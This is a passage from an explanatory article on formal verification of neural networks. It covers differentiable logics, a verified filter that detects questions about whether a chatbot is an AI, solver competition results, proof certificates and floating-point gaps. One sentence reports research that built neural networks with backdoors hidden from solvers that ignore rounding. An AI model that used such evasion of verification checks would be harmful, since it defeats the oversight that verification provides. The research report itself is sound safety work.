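| Product | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, without "not" |
| STL | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, without "not" |

Łukasiewicz logic shows how unsoundness can mislead training. In the paper's translation, the false statement 3 ≤ 1 gets a degree of truth of 1 − (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Łukasiewicz's "or" adds degrees, up to a maximum of 1, so "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" gets 1, which means fully true, and training would have nothing left to improve.

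The formalisation exposed errors in published work, which the team corrected. They also proved the soundness of STL for the first time and filled gaps in earlier proofs of shadow-lifting. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) added rules for constructing proofs in DL2 and studied a parameter in STL that controls how closely "and" resembles a minimum. In the limit, the grouping of terms joined by "and" no longer affects the result, but shadow-lifting is lost. They doubt that experiments alone can establish which logic is best, so a tool such as Vehicle may need to offer several.

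### The trouble with "for all"

Affeldt and colleagues left "for all" out of the 2024 formalisation to keep the language simple, but every definition of robustness needs it. It could be treated as a very long "and" over all inputs in a region, but there are infinitely many, so training can only examine a sample. With DL2, the total penalty grows with the size of the sample. Taking only the worst penalty avoids this, but then the other violations have no influence on that training step. An average includes every violation, but a rare one has almost no effect on it.

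Matteo Capucci proposed p-means, which lie between an average and a maximum. For penalties a₁ to aₙ, the p-mean is

((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

Suppose 99 of 100 sampled inputs satisfy the rule and one has a penalty of 0.75. The ordinary average (p = 1) is 0.0075. The result rises to 0.075 with p = 2 and about 0.47 with p = 10, and it approaches 0.75 as p grows. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) had already used a related mean for "for all", with a different p for each rule depending on how many exceptions the engineer would tolerate.

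Komendantskaya and Atkey's ARIA project studied more broadly which quantitative logics suit machine learning. Earlier logics gave formulas numerical values but still classed each proof as valid or invalid. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) proposes giving proofs numerical values too. Each rule of the logic combines the values of the preceding steps, either by multiplication or by an operation related to the p-mean. This could give training penalties a firmer basis in proof, but software would still have to estimate "for all" from a finite sample.

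### When should a chatbot disclose that it is an AI?

Small changes to an image usually produce another image. Language is harder because a network receives each sentence as a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and most vectors correspond to no sentence. The embedding gap is therefore wider than in the aircraft example, where engineers could convert a rescaled number back into metres.

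Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied a small network that decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Some laws require chatbots to answer this question truthfully, and people can phrase it in many ways. The team treated 3,400 of the data set's 6,800 sentences as requiring disclosure, including 680 ambiguous ones, on the principle of "better be safe than sorry". They also used 2,917 medical and non-medical questions, because a chatbot may need to recognise requests for medical advice.

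They first drew a tiny box around each sentence's vector, extending 0.005 in every direction. The solver ERAN verified 89% of the boxes for disclosure questions, but the boxes contained only 2% of 144,500 automatically generated variations on the sentences. Boxes ten times as wide contained 38%, but ERAN could verify none of them, and Marabou, which is more precise, could verify only 1.8%.

The researchers then used the variations to decide where to draw the boxes. They introduced typing errors, dropped or reordered words, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They converted the results to vectors and drew the smallest box containing them. A box has to line up with the coordinate axes, so if the vectors lie along a diagonal, most of it is empty. Daniel Kienitz, who worked on the geometry of data, helped solve this by rotating the coordinates to follow the directions in which the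 vectors vary most, so that the boxes fit more closely.

The boxes drawn around word changes contained 48% of the variations, although they were about the same size as the wider boxes in the first test. For an ordinary network, Marabou verified 12% of these boxes. Adding the altered sentences to the training data barely changed this share, which was 11%, but training on the worst points inside the boxes raised it to 45%. The 48% counts variations in all the boxes, including those that Marabou could not verify.

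In the final experiment, which used more varied rephrasings, Marabou verified 22% of the disclosure boxes and 73% of the medical ones. The verified boxes contained 22% and 71% of the variations, respectively. These percentages are probably so close because the authors counted the same variations they had used to draw the boxes. If so, the results provide little evidence about other questions real users might ask.

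A verified box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. The solver proves that the network puts every point in the box in the same class, but it does not check what the sentences mean. "You a chump", a variation on "Are you a chump?", fell inside a verified box for questions about being a robot. Three boxes had errors of this kind, which the paper reports as 0.09% of all 3,400 boxes, or about 0.4% of those Marabou verified. Such an error is harmless if it makes a chatbot disclose its identity after an insult, but it could let a dangerous question through if the network were certifying questions as safe to answer.

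Casadio and colleagues propose placing such a network in front of a chatbot to send sensitive questions to a system with fixed answers. On test sentences, their best filter for verification caught 99% of disclosure questions, up from 91% with ordinary training, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 96% to 85%. Casadio and colleagues also contributed the field's first language benchmark to the 2024 solver competition.

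The language model that rephrased the sentences sometimes changed their meaning. Two people checked a sample of its versions of the disclosure data, taken before Casadio and colleagues filtered out the less similar ones. One judged that 20% had the wrong label, and the other 24%. They often disagreed about which ones, partly because the right label is not always clear. For example, Casadio and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot should disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its favourite food.

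## How far can a verified result be trusted, and where does the approach stop?

The proofs about the car and the drug-dosing device both depend on a result about a network from Marabou, a large program written for speed. Komendantskaya warns that even solvers that use a sound method can give wrong answers because of bugs and rounding errors, and that an attacker could exploit this.

### How often are solvers wrong?

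The yearly solver competition gives some idea of how reliable solvers are. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of thirteen solvers on 3,373 properties in the main track. Solvers gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Eight solvers gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect, either because it was wrong or because the solver didn't supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. Agate's developer partly blamed a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples.

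Vibecheck came second and gave no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If AI can write competitive solvers this quickly, people are less likely to have read all the code, and independent evidence that the answers are correct becomes more valuable.

The competition's organisers don't usually know the right answers, so they accept a claimed proof unless another solver finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 properties of small image-recognition networks, a solver called ACT reported that all 200 held, while no other solver proved more than 123. Nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound solvers. ACT may well be right, but its score can't confirm this, because a program that always answered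 "holds" would have scored the same.

### Checking the answer instead of the solver

If a solver reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on the counterexample. A report that no counterexample exists needs other evidence. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to output a proof certificate that a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can verify.

The certificates rely on the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities that contradict each other. Suppose Marabou has reduced part of a query to two conditions:

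- x + 2y ≤ 3
- −2x − 4y ≤ −7

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding it to the second cancels everything on the left, which leaves 0 ≤ −1. This is false, so no values of x and y satisfy both. The certificate consists of the multipliers, 2 and 1. A solver may need a long search to find them, but the checker only has to multiply and add. By the Farkas lemma, such non-negative multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

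A network as a whole isn't linear, because a typical neuron outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Marabou therefore considers the two cases separately, since the neuron is linear within each. The certificate is a tree with a branch for each case and a set of multipliers at the end of each branch. It can also contain lemmas that narrow the range of a neuron. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a neuron's summed input is f₂ − f₁. The largest possible f₂ minus the smallest possible f₁ is 1, so the neuron can't output more than 1. The checker confirms each such step and accepts the proof only if every part of the tree passes.

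Isac's checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it could make rounding errors of its own, and nobody had proved its code correct. Remi Desmartin, Komendantskaya and their colleagues rebuilt it in Imandra, which can calculate with exact numbers and prove theorems about the programs it runs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, Imarabou, as the first checker for neural networks with a certified core. The core is the part that applies the Farkas lemma. The team restated the lemma in a more general form, for systems of linear polynomials, and proved in Imandra that the checker uses it soundly.

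Exact arithmetic makes the checker slower. The 2023 paper describes the overhead of exact numbers as low, but says that Imandra's reasoning environment isn't optimised for running programs. The team could extract the code to OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and run it outside that environment. Cordeiro and colleagues later reported that precise arithmetic led to "limited performance". They suggest implementing the same algorithm in several languages to find the best compromise between precision and speed. An engineer might use a fast checker during development and the exact one for the network that goes into the car.

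In an earlier project, CheckINN (2022), Desmartin, Grant Passmore, Komendantskaya and Daggitt wrote networks as programs in Imandra's own language and reasoned about them directly there. Daggitt and colleagues report that such attempts in Imandra, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL all had trouble with larger networks and supported only three kinds of network operation, compared with about 3,500 in PyTorch, the standard training software. With certificates, the solver does the search outside the theorem prover, so the prover only has to check the result.

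Marabou was the only known solver that offered certificates, according to the 2023 paper. Other teams have since begun to work on them, and Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require them eventually. Komendantskaya considers it harder to check the results of newer solvers that prove a system is safe with a certain probability. This will require theorem provers with good libraries for probability theory.

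### What Vehicle adds to the chain

A certificate shows that Marabou answered its query correctly, but Vehicle's compiler produces that query. If the compiler translates the specification wrongly, Marabou may prove the wrong property. Atkey, Daggitt and Kokke formalised Vehicle in Agda and proved results about its translations for training and for solvers. Their proofs concern a mathematical description of the compiler, not the separate Haskell program that engineers run.

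Daggitt and colleagues give a proof on paper for Vehicle's export to theorem provers. The hard part is deciding how to export expressions that are either true or false. A theorem prover can calculate whether a particular number is below zero, so Vehicle can export that as a calculation. The prover can't calculate whether a network has a property for every input, because it doesn't have the weights, so Vehicle exports that as a mathematical statement. The proof shows that choosing between the two forms this way preserves the meaning of the specification, provided that several other parts of the compiler work correctly.

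The theorem doesn't cover the last step, in which Vehicle writes out the specification in each prover's syntax. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust the compiler, but consider the risk of a mismatch low because Vehicle is a small and simple language. The missing brackets in the Rocq file for the car look like a mistake in this step, which suggests that the risk isn't negligible.

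The theorem prover also doesn't check the solver's result. In Rocq and Imandra, the result becomes an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof. In Isabelle/HOL, it becomes an explicit assumption, so readers can see that the final theorem depends on it. If the solver wrongly reports that the car's network has the property, the theorem still holds for networks that do have it, but it doesn't apply to the one in the car, and the prover can't detect the error.

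Agda and Rocq can use Vehicle to detect whether the network file has changed since Marabou checked it. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't yet have this feature. Daggitt and colleagues hope to bring solvers' proofs into Imandra and check them with the certified checker. This would remove the need to trust Marabou, but not Vehicle.

### The implementation gap

Most solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the deployed network usually runs on 32-bit floating-point numbers. Near 100 million, these are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. Computing (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the idealised network and the running code the implementation gap.

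Floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard developed a method that takes a network proved safe over the real numbers and searches for floating-point inputs that violate the safety property. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a solver can't detect if it ignores rounding. A solver can also find a counterexample that doesn't occur in the running network.

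Discrepancies can come from file conversion and hardware as well as rounding. Engineers convert networks to a standard file format, ONNX, before verification, and nobody has proved these conversions correct. ONNX doesn't specify the order of additions, which can affect the result, and software may choose different algorithms on different graphics chips. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy across devices for a complete image-recognition pipeline, though that figure includes the effect of camera noise.

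The 2026 competition shows how awkward this is even for specialists. Earlier organisers let counterexamples miss the specification by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. The new rules require the counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the solver still gets full points, but its counterexample doesn't count against solvers that claimed a proof.

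On a benchmark of 50 properties for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 and violations for the other 16, but Vibecheck reported 17 violations. At least one property must therefore have both a proof and a counterexample, yet neither solver lost points, probably because of the new tolerance rule. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't settle such borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network.

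One remedy is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the system needs. The crosswind proof has no margin, because its limits add up to exactly the 3 units between the centre and the edge of the road. To add one, an engineer could tighten the network's limit from 1.25 to 1.24 and separately prove that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.01. Running the network on whole numbers avoids some of these problems but needs different solvers. Tools that verify the actual code work poorly on programs as large as neural networks.

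### Five features that no tool combines

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that these are largely problems of programming-language design. They list five features a verification tool should have: a language with an exact mathematical meaning, support for the embedding gap, support for the implementation gap, proof certificates, and training for the specified property. None of the tools they reviewed had all five. The table shows four of those tools and the two solutions the paper proposes. A "Yes" in the table can mean partial support.

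| Tool or proposal | Exact meaning | Embedding gap | Implementation gap | Certificates | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CAISAR | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Marabou | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| α,β-CROWN | No | No | No | No | No |
| Single language (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal interfaces (proposed) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

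α,β-CROWN has none of these features, yet it won the 2026 competition, which rewards correct answers within a time limit.

The first proposal is a single language for training networks, running them and proving properties about them. Its types would be detailed enough to contain whole specifications, so a program that passed the type-checker would need no separate certificate. If a specification required real numbers, the compiler would reject code that used floating-point numbers instead. The paper presents this as an ideal. Developers already depend on Python and existing solvers, and checking such detailed types is slow.

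They consider formal interfaces more realistic. Existing tools would stay separate, but each would have a published, exact description of what it does and would ideally produce certificates for its results. A compiler could then combine the tools, much as Vehicle already does. Industry has worked this way on critical software for decades. But they acknowledge that this route leaves the implementation gap open, so a car could still run code that behaves differently from the network in the proof.

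VNN-LIB, the standard format for solver queries, originally had no formal definition, and different solvers accepted slightly different versions of it. It could also describe only one network at a time. In May 2026, Daggitt and three co-authors published VNN-LIB 2.0, which has a formal grammar and type rules. It allows non-linear conditions, as well as properties that involve several networks.

Every benchmark in the competition's main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version by July. The cruise-control benchmark, which has non-linear conditions, existed only in the new format. Komendantskaya's braking rule is also non-linear, so connecting Vehicle to one of the solvers that handled this benchmark might be enough to check the rule. VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't define the networks, which are still stored in ONNX format. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image recognition, in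 a single sentence with no mathematical definition. A working group has begun to draft a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

### How large a network can solvers handle?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, which required the classification to stay the same under small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. Language models with published sizes have reached about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

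The type of network matters as well as its size. Language models are transformers, whose calculations are harder to bound than those of VGG16. One of the competition's benchmarks uses two transformers that classify images. These networks, which ACT reported as fully verified, have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The designers simplified the networks to make verification easier, but also left the easiest images out of the benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, each of which allowed every pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. The developers of NeuralSAT have begun work on GPT-style models, but this work is still far short of a proof about a current chatbot.

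Komendantskaya's own work on language avoids this problem by verifying only the small filter in front of the chatbot, a network with about 4,000 parameters. She, Casadio, Arnaboldi and Tanvi Dinkar turned this work into the competition's language benchmark, safeNLP. They argue in their description of the benchmark that developers should provide "firm, and if possible, formal, guarantees" that a chatbot will disclose that it isn't human.

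In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 safeNLP properties within the limit of 20 seconds per property. Only 418 held, and the other 662 had counterexamples. Faster solvers would no longer help for networks of this size. The networks misclassify points in most of the regions, even though the team trained them to resist this, so progress depends on better training or better-drawn regions.

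### Can anyone specify harm?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, argues that the physical world and human harm are hard to specify formally. A proof establishes facts about a mathematical model, and nobody has a model of the human body, let alone of society, that is accurate enough to define every kind of harm.

The argument applies most strongly to "guaranteed safe AI", a programme that David Dalrymple and others set out in 2024. They propose equipping advanced AI systems with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that proves the system meets that specification. Dalrymple also designed the ARIA programme that funded Komendantskaya's project with Atkey.

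Her group's proofs have the same three parts on a much smaller scale. For the car, the model of the world is a few lines of arithmetic about position, speed and wind. Komendantskaya is ambitious about such systems, which she calls "the next holy grail for formal verification". But she claims only that the method proves a program meets a stated specification, with a compiler that preserves the guarantee. That proof does not establish whether the specification captures everything people mean by safety.

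Her co-authors accept part of Dickson's point. Cordeiro and colleagues write that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in practice. Researchers instead draw small regions around the training data and hope that these are representative. For a chatbot that might manipulate someone or give dangerous advice, there is no agreed rule to translate into mathematics, and a faster solver wouldn't change that.

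The objection is weaker for braking distances and drug concentrations, because engineers and doctors already rely on models of these quantities and test the models by experiment. A proof can't show that the model of the patient is right, but it makes the model explicit, so a pharmacologist can criticise it. If a patient received an overdose despite the proof, investigators could concentrate on the model, the running code and any unverified tools the proof relied on.
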